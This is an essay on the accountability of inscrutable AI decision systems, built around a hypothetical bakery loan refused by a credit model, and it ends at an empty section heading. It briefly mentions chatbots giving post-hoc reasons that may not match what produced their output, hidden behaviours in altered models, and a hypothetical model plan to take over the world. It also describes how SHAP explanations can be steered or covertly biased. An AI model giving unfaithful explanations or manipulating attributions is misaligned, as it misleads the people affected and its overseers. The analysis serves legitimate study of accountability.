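# Accountability and trustworthiness of AI systems that cannot explain themselves

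## What accountability asks for, and what a learned system cannot supply

Someone is accountable when they must explain and justify their actions to a person or body that can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) recounts that elected officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year, and that those who lost its confidence could face trial, exile or death. Today banks, hospitals, employers and public offices leave part of their decision-making to learned systems, software whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters fitted to data rather than from rules that people wrote. Many of these systems are inscrutable, meaning that even a person with full access to every part cannot see why the system produced a particular output. A person affected by such a decision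 may therefore ask for a reason that nobody can truthfully give.

In a hypothetical case, the owner of a bakery asks her bank for 20,000 euros to replace two ovens. A loan officer reads the file and refuses. When she asks why, the officer tells her that takings fell in two of the last four quarters and that the repayments would take more than a third of her profit. She replies that roadworks had closed the street until March. The officer can check this and change the decision, or stand by it and explain why the roadworks make no difference. If she is still unhappy, she can go to the branch manager, who can overrule the officer. If the officer is found to be turning down applicants from one part of town while approving similar ones from elsewhere, the bank can discipline the officer and a court can make the bank pay.

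The officer's explanation may be false, because people misremember their reasons and some lie about them. But the manager can still compare a stated reason with the file and with other files the officer approved, and then ask further questions.

Now suppose she applies on the bank's website instead, where a learned model scores the same file. The model returns 0.31, an estimate of the chance that she will default. The bank refuses anyone above 0.20, so it sends her a refusal. When she calls to ask why, an employee can tell her the number and the cutoff. A manager can still overrule the refusal, and the bank can retrain the model or withdraw it, which is a sort of discipline. Giving reasons and answering questions is harder, because no one has a reason on record for 0.31 and she cannot put her point about the roadworks to the model. An employee could type in higher takings, run the model again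 and perhaps get 0.18. That would show her what the model returns for a bakery with better figures, but not why a bad quarter should count against her once its cause has gone. Software can also generate a reason after the fact, and a chatbot will readily write one, but that reason may not match what produced the output.

### How developers make a learned system

The bank cannot look up the rule behind the 0.31 because nobody wrote one. Developers begin with records of, say, 300,000 past loans, each with a few hundred facts about the borrower and a note of whether the borrower repaid. They choose a general form for the model, which is a long series of simple calculations containing perhaps a million adjustable numbers. These numbers, called parameters, start at random values.

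A training program then runs a past loan through the model and compares the result with what happened. Suppose the model returns 0.40 for a borrower who repaid, when the right answer was 0. For each of the million parameters, the program works out whether raising or lowering it slightly would have brought the 0.40 closer to 0, and moves it a tiny step in that direction. It does the same for the other loans and goes through the whole set many times, until the model's predictions on loans held back from training stop improving. The finished model keeps the parameter values it has at that point.

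People chose which records to use, what to count as a default, which errors to penalise and where to put the cutoff, and someone can answer for each of those choices. But no one chose the parameter values. Nobody decided that two weak quarters, combined with rented premises and a young business account, should raise the score by a given amount, and the model may not follow any rule that could be put this way. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, calls the meaning of these values "virtually unknowable" in the most advanced systems. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are made in a similar way. Their developers train them to predict the next piece of a text and then, as Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) describe in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies, adjust them with further supervised training and reinforcement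 learning.

Some fitted models are fairly easy to interpret. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) describes the most interpretable models as those with few inputs, each of which moves the result in a consistent direction. A bank could print such a model on one page. Larger models are harder to interpret, for reasons of secrecy and expertise as well as size. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, describes deep learning and large language models as often difficult to explain, and treats this as a problem for both financial firms and their regulators.

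The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues in *Accountability in Computer Systems* (2020) that learned systems miss a stage of review. Engineers usually settle on a rule, write it down as requirements and check the product against them before anyone relies on it. When training fills in the details, nobody gives the rule even the basic scrutiny that engineers and policymakers give to rules they draft themselves. The bank's credit committee may have approved the model, but it never debated the rule used to refuse the bakery, because that rule was never written down.

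### Actor and forum

Writers use the word accountability loosely. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations alone, which found 113 distinct conceptions of it. Much of the work on AI goes back to one narrow definition, which the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens proposed in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) to find out whether European Union bodies answered to anyone. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can then put questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

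Scholars have disagreed about whether the last part, the possibility of consequences, belongs in the definition. Bovens keeps it because it separates being held to account from voluntarily giving out information, even if no one ever imposes the consequences. He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the scheme to AI and holds that accountability requires sanctions. Kun also regards punishment as a way to steer later conduct, and so adds a final step in which someone updates the system.

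The loan model falls short of this definition because it cannot give an account and so largely cannot be questioned. It can still face consequences, though in an altered form. Lechterman reports the view of Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that an AI system can be accountable without being responsible, since people can modify or delete it. That is true, and it covers Kun's updates, but it leaves out an effect that Bovens also values. Actors who expect criticism adjust beforehand. A loan officer who knows that the manager reads refusals will take more care over the next one. The model has no job to lose, so the people who build, buy and run it have to anticipate criticism instead.

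This is a good reason to treat the bank as the actor. Bovens's definition allows it, since an actor can be an organisation, and courts often deal directly with the organisation to avoid working out which employee did what. A longer list of features shows what changes when the organisation is the actor. The philosophers Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi analyse accountability by its context, range, agent, forum, standards, process and implications. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), a survey of research, uses much the same features, which it traces to Bovens. It takes from Novelli and colleagues four goals that the features serve: compliance, report, oversight and enforcement. The features apply to the bakery's case as follows.

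| Feature | When the officer refuses | When the model's score leads to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Small-business lending at a regulated bank | The same |
| Range (what the account covers) | This refusal, and the officer's record of refusals | The choice of data, the testing and the cutoff; for this refusal, only a score |
| Agent | The officer, with the bank behind | The bank as deployer (the organisation using the system on others) and the provider that built it |
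| Forum | Applicant, manager, regulator, court | The same |
| Standards | Credit policy, discrimination law | The same, plus targets for accuracy |
| Process | Conversation, written reasons, appeal | A letter, an appeal to staff who cannot see the reason, checks on many decisions at once |
| Implications | Reversal, discipline, compensation | Reversal, retraining or withdrawal, compensation from the bank |

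The bank can give a full account of how it came to use the model, but almost none of why the model scored this bakery at 0.31. This also limits some of the remedies it can offer. The remedies Cranefield and Oren list include correcting the error, paying compensation, punishing those at fault and guaranteeing that the failure will not happen again. The bank can lend her the money or compensate her without knowing what went wrong inside the model, but guaranteeing that the failure will not happen again is much harder without that knowledge.

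The row for the forum also leaves out a distinction that Lechterman borrows from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, between accountability to those who delegated a task and accountability to those whom one may have wronged. Lechterman applies it to the World Bank, which reports closely to the governments that authorise it but which critics call unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, a lender's directors may receive default figures every month and be satisfied that the model is accountable to them, while the bakery owner has received nothing she can use.

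Loi and Spielkamp (2021) argue in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* that inscrutable models are less to blame than people tend to assume, and that the problem lies in delegation. They describe a public servant who ranks job candidates with rating software because management encourages it and time is short. The public servant gives honest reasons when asked, but no reasonable questioner should accept them, because poor training has left this person unaware that the software does not suit the post and unable to say why it ranks people as it does. The argument also applies to the bakery, since a one-page scorecard would not help the owner if the bank employee on the phone had never learned to read it. But the bank could fix that by training the employee or asking the provider, whereas the provider of an inscrutable model has no better answer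 to pass on.

### Transparency, explanation, responsibility and liability

Writers on AI often use these four words as if they meant accountability, and the bakery case helps distinguish them. Transparency means making information available. A bank that publishes its model's code and default rates is transparent, but it has not accounted to anyone if no one has the standing to question it about the bakery. Publishing information may not even inform people. Lechterman notes that when Reddit released the code of its content-moderation algorithm, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it.

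An explanation makes an output understandable to a person. A letter saying that weak takings raised the score would, if true, explain the refusal but leave open whether weak takings justified it. Chaturvedi and colleagues call explainability without accountability "description without judgement".

Someone is responsible for an outcome when their relation to it makes it appropriate to praise them, blame them or demand their reasons. A developer who knowingly trained the model on faulty records is responsible for the bad refusals that result, even if no forum ever demands an explanation. People can also be held accountable for harm they did not cause. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) observes that institutions may designate someone for their wealth, their ability to give explanations or their place in the hierarchy. A bank might name its chief risk officer for reasons like these.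 People also dispute whether there are harms for which no one is responsible.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, and it can exist without blame. If the law made the bank compensate anyone its model wrongly refused, the bank would owe the bakery money no matter how careful its staff had been.

The distinctions matter in practice because the other demands depend on accountability to be effective. Many official guidelines call for transparent and explainable AI, but Williams and colleagues argue that it is hard to see how these guidelines can take effect unless someone has to answer for failing to provide transparency and explainability.

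### Whose standards

Suppose the bank could answer every question about the 0.31. The owner might still object that a lender should not penalize a baker for roadworks, and the bank might reply that a lender has to consider the risk of default, whatever causes it. Accountability cannot settle that disagreement. Lechterman argues that its main purpose is to verify compliance with agreed standards, not to determine what they should be. Even officials who faithfully carry out a genocidal regime's orders are, in many respects, thoroughly accountable.

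Lechterman gives the example of a credit-rating algorithm whose designers intend to widen access to loans, curb the whims of loan officers and reduce defaults. The algorithm may achieve all of this and still treat certain people unfairly. Whether that counts as wrongdoing depends on how much weight one gives to intentions, actions and results, and moral theories differ about that. Kroll similarly finds several standards for judging a credit score: whether it rates risk correctly, whether the lender could defend it in litigation, and whether the distribution of risk it reveals is one a society ought to accept. The bakery owner could be wrong to dispute the score's accuracy but have a strong case that society should not accept the distribution of risk behind it. Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Institutionalizing explainability in credit scoring*, find that current rules grant rights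 and impose duties without specifying what a sufficient explanation is.

Lechterman sees value in accountability even while the moral questions remain open. Accounts help expose wrongs that nearly everyone condemns, and they help people work out better standards. For example, once the loan officer has said that repayments may not exceed a third of profit, the credit committee can decide that a third is too strict, or that temporary losses should not count. With only a score of 0.31, the committee has much less to amend, at least until someone collects thousands of scores and looks for a pattern.

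## What makes a system inscrutable

The bank's employee may be unable to say why the model scored the bakery at 0.31 for any of three reasons. The provider may keep the model's workings secret, the employee may lack the training to understand them, or the calculation, with its million parameters, may be too large for even a trained employee to follow. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes these three forms of opacity. The third is what makes a system inscrutable, and the law has no remedy for it, although it has long had remedies for secrecy and lack of expertise.

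### Secrecy, expertise and scale

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, makes a similar division into proprietary, complex and natural opacity. He and Burrell differ slightly over expertise. For Burrell, the difficulty is that few people can read code, and she considers wider education as a remedy. Chesterman attributes the difficulty to the system itself, which several IT teams may have patched over the years, and points out that governments and judges already call in experts for such problems.

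Companies usually keep a system secret because they have paid for it and do not want competitors to copy it. A court can order a company to disclose the system, but it often takes an expert to understand what is disclosed. Volkswagen, for example, wrote code to cheat regulators' emissions tests, making its cars seem to pollute less than they did in normal use. A regulator who obtained the code would have needed an engineer to read it, but a competent engineer could have found the instructions responsible. Investigators could then have asked who wrote them and on whose orders.

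A court order and an expert would not have been enough to explain AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its programmers could see every parameter and knew the system as well as anyone could, but Chesterman notes that they could not explain how it came up with its strategies, which included a move that Lee thought no human would have played. Burrell attributes this kind of opacity to a mismatch between training and human reasoning, since nothing in the training procedure favours a result that breaks down into steps a person could follow. A programmer can print out every multiplication behind a move and still not understand why the program played it.

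Opacity hardly matters in a board game. Chesterman thinks good results can be enough in parts of medicine too, where regulators approve a drug because trials show that it works, even if nobody knows quite how. A court's decision is different because the judge has to assess one person's case, and a forecast drawn from many other cases can't replace that assessment. Chesterman concludes that where a system is naturally opaque, people must find new forms of explanation, accept that some decisions will go unexplained, or keep machines out of those decisions.

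### The sentencing score in State v. Loomis

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included high scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The trial judge cited the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company behind COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret, so he could not challenge how it weighed the facts about him.

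The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Chesterman recounts the court's reasoning that other independent factors supported the sentence and that the score was "not determinative". But the court had reservations about the software and required any future use to come with a written advisement about the program's proprietary nature and the limits of its accuracy.

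The main obstacle in Loomis's case was secrecy, though writers often cite him as a man sentenced by an inscrutable machine. The company's guide for practitioners describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five items, including age, age at first arrest and history of violence. If a court had ordered the company to disclose the weights, a defence expert could have calculated that score by hand and shown the judge which facts had raised it most. The Wisconsin court instead relied on a warning, which may make judges more careful but doesn't let them or the defendant check the calculation.

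Disclosing the formula would not have answered all of Loomis's objections. He also complained that the score described people who resembled him rather than him as an individual, and seeing the formula would only have confirmed this.

### Rules that anyone can follow and nobody can make sense of

The bank could replace its model with a one-page scorecard that, among other things, added five points for applications sent before nine in the morning. The provider would keep nothing secret, and anyone could work out a score with simple addition. The bakery owner, who applied at noon, would know exactly why she fell short. She would still want to know what the time of day has to do with repaying a loan, and the bank might only be able to tell her that the pattern held in its records.

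In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas (2018) distinguish this complaint from inscrutability. They call a model inscrutable when its rules are too numerous and entangled for a person to grasp, and nonintuitive when a person can grasp the rules but cannot explain sensibly why they hold. Court orders and experts cannot help with a nonintuitive rule, because nothing about it is hidden. Selbst and Barocas do not want lenders to reject every such rule, because people use learned models partly to find patterns they would have missed. They recommend asking about the process that produced the model: what the developers were trying to predict, what they considered and rejected, and why they thought the pattern would last.

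Those questions would settle the matter in a hypothetical credit case from *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018), in which a model learns to use the quality of a borrower's clothes. Clothing quality might well correlate strongly with income, but wearing nice clothes does not make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers who learned of the rule could dress up. Kroll would have the lender reject the model during validation, before using it to score anyone.

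### The argument from inscrutability

Critics of learned systems often reason roughly as follows.

1. Nobody can understand how a learned model reaches its outputs.
2. Nobody can account for what nobody can understand.
3. So when an organisation acts on a learned model's outputs, its conduct escapes accountability.

Kroll rejects both premises. He thinks the first takes "understand" too narrowly, as if it could only mean tracing a tool's machinery. People can also understand a system by its design, which covers what its makers wanted it to do, how they built it, and why they built it that way. They can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the team considered, and how anyone knows that the product meets the requirements in practice. Makers of safety-critical software already answer such questions in assurance cases, documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works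 as intended.

If the makers will not share their design records, outsiders can still study the system's inputs and outputs. The news organisation ProPublica, working without the secret formula behind COMPAS, compared its scores with later arrests and found that it wrongly rated Black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll explains that this gap follows mathematically from the two groups' different arrest rates and the designers' requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone. A forum could ask the designers to defend that requirement without seeing the formula. Chesterman describes how Amazon's programmers found that a résumé-screening system trained on ten years of data treated women's applications less favourably than men's. That pattern was reason enough to shut the system down, regardless of how it had treated any single résumé.

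Inputs are even easier to check. According to a commentary published by the London School of Economics, people can still learn which data sets went into a credit score and object to some of them, such as health records, even if the score is too complex for anyone to understand. Proxies weaken this check, since a model without health records may infer much the same information from people's purchases.

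Kroll disputes the second premise on the grounds that an organisation accounts for its decision to use a tool. Someone judged the tool good enough for the job, and a forum can examine that person's grounds. Doctors cannot foresee how every treatment will turn out, but we hold them to a standard of care and punish those who fall below it. By the same reasoning, a bank cannot excuse itself by saying that it cannot explain its model. Kroll calls it malpractice to use a model without finding out whether it is fit for the purpose.

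This is a strong reply to the conclusion as stated. The bank cannot excuse a discriminatory lending record by pointing to the size of its model. But the reply depends on forums being able to obtain the design records, and Kroll concedes that the people who need them for review generally cannot. It also works better for a credit score, which has one purpose, than for a large language model, which its provider sells for thousands of purposes. If a bank uses a chatbot to summarise loan files, the provider may never have asked whether the chatbot was fit for that, so the bank has to find out for itself. Even complete design records would not contain the rule that led to the bakery's rejection, since nobody reviews the rule a model learns, as Kroll points out in his later chapter on accountability.

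The reply is weakest when the question is about a single output. Suppose the bank has done everything Kroll asks, and its tests show that of every 100 applicants scored near 0.31, 31 default and 69 repay. The owner thinks the roadworks put her among the 69, but the design records and test results contain no evidence on whether she is right. Kroll points out that engineers can make any system's outputs reproducible, so the bank could run her file again and get the same score. That would rule out a clerical error or tampering, but it would not tell her why she was scored 0.31.

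Kroll acknowledges that it is hard to say why an advertising system showed a particular advertisement to a particular person at a particular moment. He calls this a design choice, since the company could have built a system that let it explain. The bank, too, could have chosen a scorecard. If a scorecard would have predicted defaults about as well, the bank owes its applicants a good reason for preferring a model that nobody can follow. If the model predicts much better, the bank can defend its choice, but the owner still does not learn why it refused her.

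### Do people do any better?

The loan officer is hardly transparent either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had mattered when the researchers suggested it. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down.

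Language models may have a similar limit. Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude can describe only a small part of its processing, and that the far larger remainder is automatic.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) conclude that many demands for explainable AI apply a double standard. When a loan officer turns down a bakery, we judge the refusal by what the officer believed about the bakery and what the bank was trying to achieve, without asking how the officer's brain produced the decision. They call this the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining behaviour by beliefs and aims rather than by the underlying mechanism. They argue that explanations of algorithmic decisions should work at the same level,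 and that rules requiring more would set a higher standard than is useful.

Jocelyn Maclure (2021), in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason*, replies that the comparison considers the human decision-maker in isolation. Most decisions about people's rights and opportunities are made within institutions, which developed partly because individual minds are unreliable. A judge hears both sides, writes reasons, and knows that an appeal court may read them. The officer works with a credit policy and a file, and reports to a manager who may uncover a dislike of bakers that the officer would not admit or was unaware of.

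Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) go further in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, defending a double standard for some situations, including automated transport. Their position is easy to appreciate when a self-driving car crashes because it failed to brake. Engineers cannot learn which part to repair from a description of what the car was aiming at, and every other car running the same software may have the same fault.

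The bakery owner wanted a reason she could dispute, and a loan officer could have given her one. A stated reason also binds the officer to some extent, since the next applicant can ask for the same treatment. Expecting such a reason from the bank when it uses a model holds it to the same standard as before. Zerilli and colleagues are right that requiring access to a decision-maker's inner workings holds models to a higher standard than people, but the bakery owner didn't ask for that.

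One advantage of a model over a loan officer is that the bank can rerun a file with one entry changed as often as it likes. This wouldn't work with a loan officer, who gets tired and remembers the last file. Applicants can fairly expect a bank that uses a model to run such experiments.

### How far researchers can read a model

The first premise of the argument from inscrutability depends partly on the state of science, which has changed in 2026. Neural networks, the models behind chatbots and most image recognition, consist of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from earlier parts of the network, multiplies them by parameters, adds up the results and outputs a number called its activation. Researchers can record every activation, but many neurons were hard to interpret because they seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image-recognition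 network called InceptionV1, responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts that rarely occur together. If so, reading single neurons would be pointless, so researchers trained second models to separate the concepts. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts how this work raised great hopes in 2023 and disappointed them within two years. Different teams got different results from the same model, and a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no religious content. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious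 reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous, now thinks he misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. The cats and cars the neuron responds to share a V shape. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have several functions branched out from one. He describes a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

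Cammarata audited Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023 his project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons, but in a different model. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison, in which he returned to the 2023 model with better tools and found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Cammarata warns that all such figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as a single function.

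Other tests support this. Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron seemed to mix unrelated concepts because it was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in each case it was adding the word "John". They also concluded that facts are spread across neurons, because making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

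In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons and then tested the descriptions. Given only a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was fairly easy because the alternatives were random passages. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with guesses based on its description. This restored 73% of the recoverable performance that the model lost when they switched the neuron off. They accept that some neurons mix meanings.

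If Cammarata is right, some of the opacity that seemed due to scale was due to the observer. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *I Can See Everything* as saying that calling a neuron mixed is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron". Several researchers think he has gone too far. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, and thinks the essay is too generous about what counts as one meaning. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because researchers can know what most of the parts respond to but very little about what the parts do together.

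Some doubt remains about the residual stream, the running total that every layer of a language model reads from and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that neurons are probably free of superposition but expects to find it in the residual stream. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether these interpretability methods work on models whose design the laboratories do not publish.

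### From readable parts to a reason

Even if researchers correctly labelled every neuron in the bank's model, a list of the neurons activated by the bakery's file would help the owner no more than a list of parameters. This assumption is generous, since the 2026 studies covered image and language models. One neuron might respond to falling takings, another to rented premises and another to young business accounts, and the file would activate 4,000 of them to different degrees.

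The labels also leave out how the neurons combine. The neuron for rented premises might raise the score of a young business and lower that of an old one, depending on the other neurons. Nanda gives the example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects, which might combine with one for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world. Someone who had labelled both neurons correctly would still not know about the plan.

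Researchers can trace combinations, but slowly. Anthropic reported in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits its tools revealed, even for prompts of only tens of words. AI agents can now do some of this work. So far, people have mostly put readable neurons to narrower uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text, usually less well than classifiers trained for the job, and to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's own interpretability team has moved away from its goal of decomposing models completely. The team now spends much of its effort investigating particular incidents, often asking what a model was "thinking" when it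 did something it should not have done. The bakery owner asked a similar question, but a bank refuses loans every day, and pursuing the question for even one incident takes a team of specialists.

The bank would have to summarize the 4,000 activations in a sentence or two for them to be useful to her. A summary that short leaves out nearly everything, so someone has to check that what remains is what produced the score. Suppose the check succeeds, and the bank can truthfully tell her that two weak quarters, in a young business with rented premises, account for most of the 0.31. She then knows the cause of her refusal, but if the pattern is nonintuitive, like the points for applying before nine, the cause may not look like a reason. If it looks sensible, she can still bring up the roadworks, and someone at the bank has to answer her.

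## Whether explanations of a model's output are true

Suppose the bank writes to the bakery owner that two weak quarters were the main reason for her score of 0.31. She will probably believe it, since a loan officer might have given the same reason, but it may be false. The model might have returned much the same score after four good quarters, because she rents her premises and opened her business account only recently.

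Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces people or resembles the reasons a person would give, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model produced its output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to language models, but it applies equally well to credit scores. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, if a bank told an applicant that it had rejected her because she applied too late in the day, she would find the explanation absurd, but it would be faithful if the model had learned to favour applications sent before nine.

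Researchers test what an explanation implies about other cases, because nobody can look up the true explanation of a score and compare the bank's letter with it. If weak quarters were the main reason for the 0.31, raising the takings in her file and running the model again should lower the score a lot. Reruns like this are the basis of most work on post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the fact, and on self-explanations, which a language model writes about its own output.

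### Fitting a simple formula around one case

A model with a million parameters may still behave simply when it scores very similar files. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method based on this idea, called Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). A bank could use LIME on the bakery's file as follows.

1. The software makes several thousand altered copies of the file, changing the takings in some, the premises in others, and several entries at once in many.
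2. It runs every copy through the bank's model and records the scores.
3. It marks copies that resemble the real file as important and very different copies as unimportant.
4. It fits a simple formula to the scores, usually a weighted sum of a few entries, and tries hardest to match the important copies.
5. It presents the weights in that formula as the explanation.

LIME looks for the formula g that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures the mismatch between g and the bank's model f, π gives nearby copies more weight, and Ω penalizes formulas that use too many entries.

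The owner might then learn that weak takings added 0.09 to her score and rented premises 0.05. These numbers describe the simple formula, and they describe the bank's model only if the two agree closely on files like hers, which Ribeiro and colleagues call local faithfulness. They acknowledge that there may be no simple formula that fits if the model's scores vary erratically even among near-identical files. The software can at least measure how far the two disagree, and a bank that finds a large mismatch should not send the explanation. The explanation can also fail because of the terms it uses. For example, a list of patches in a picture cannot explain why a model labels photographs as retro if the reason is their sepia tint.

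LIME has proved useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer can see from this that the program will fail on posts from elsewhere, even if the weights LIME gives to each word are inexact. But an applicant who wants to know which fact counted most against her needs the weights to be about right.

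### Dividing a score among its inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a method called SHAP, which divides a model's score among its inputs. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. The difficulty in both settings is that the contribution of one participant or input depends on the others. A poor postcode might hardly matter for an applicant with a high income but ruin the chances of one with a low income. Shapley's solution is to add the participants one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each one contributes.

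A much smaller loan model might use only income and postcode. It returns an approval score, so here a higher number is better. One applicant gets 0.20, and the bank refuses the loan. To find out what the model would return without the applicant's income, the software replaces that income with the incomes of other people, called the reference group, and averages the scores.

Suppose reference group A is everyone who applied to the bank that year. The average score is 0.50 when nothing is known about the applicant, 0.40 when only income is known, and 0.45 when only postcode is known. When both are known, the score is the actual 0.20. Income lowers the score by 0.10 if the software adds it first (from 0.50 to 0.40) and by 0.25 if the software adds it after postcode (from 0.45 to 0.20). The average drop is 0.175, so income receives −0.175. Postcode lowers the score by 0.05 when it comes first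 and by 0.20 when it comes second, so it receives −0.125. Together they account for the whole drop of 0.30, and the bank can report that income was the main reason.

Now suppose the software uses reference group B, people whose incomes resemble the applicant's but who mostly live in other postcodes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, nothing known | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Income known | 0.40 | 0.28 |
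| Postcode known | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Both known | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Income's share | −0.175 | −0.02 |
| Postcode's share | −0.125 | −0.08 |

Postcode is now the main reason, and its share is four times that of income. The model, the applicant and the score of 0.20 have not changed, and the arithmetic is correct both times. The comparison with group A explains why the applicant scored lower than applicants in general, and the comparison with group B explains why the applicant scored lower than people with similar incomes. A letter that gives a main reason without naming the comparison group could mislead the applicant about either comparison.

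The same method extends to any number of inputs. If v(S) is the average score given only the inputs in a set S, the share of an input i is the average, over all possible orders, of v(S with i added) − v(S), where S contains the inputs that came before i. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of shares, only this one meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the score, a missing input must have a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

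That proof does not help anyone choose a reference group. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), a paper on finding reasons for credit refusals, compares refused applicants with people who passed. It describes two ways to select those people and notes that Shapley's formula requires neither. It also finds that a share can be too coarse for a refusal letter. When revolving credit counts against an applicant, the lender cannot tell from that share whether the applicant owed too much, had used too much of their limit or had too low a limit.

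*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey, treats dependence on the comparison as correct behaviour as long as whoever reports the result states the comparison used. This is reasonable, but the effect can be large. The survey describes a test of a related method, integrated gradients, in which changing the comparison from zero to the average reversed the sign for most inputs, so that a fact that had counted in someone's favour now counted against them.

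The people who calculate the shares also have to decide how to fill in missing values when inputs are correlated, as income and postcode often are. If they combine values freely, the model scores people who are very unlikely to exist, such as someone on the minimum wage living in the most expensive street in town. If they allow only realistic combinations, they need estimates that are often impossible to obtain. The survey shows that when two inputs are perfectly correlated, the two approaches can give shares that differ by any factor.

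These choices leave room for manipulation. A bank that feared being accused of discriminating by neighbourhood could use group A and report income as the main reason without stating a false number. *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge et al., 2023) studies a covert version, in which someone biases the sample of people used to represent the reference group. A regulator could reduce the risk by making lenders commit to a reference group before they calculate any shares.

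### Different answers from the same method

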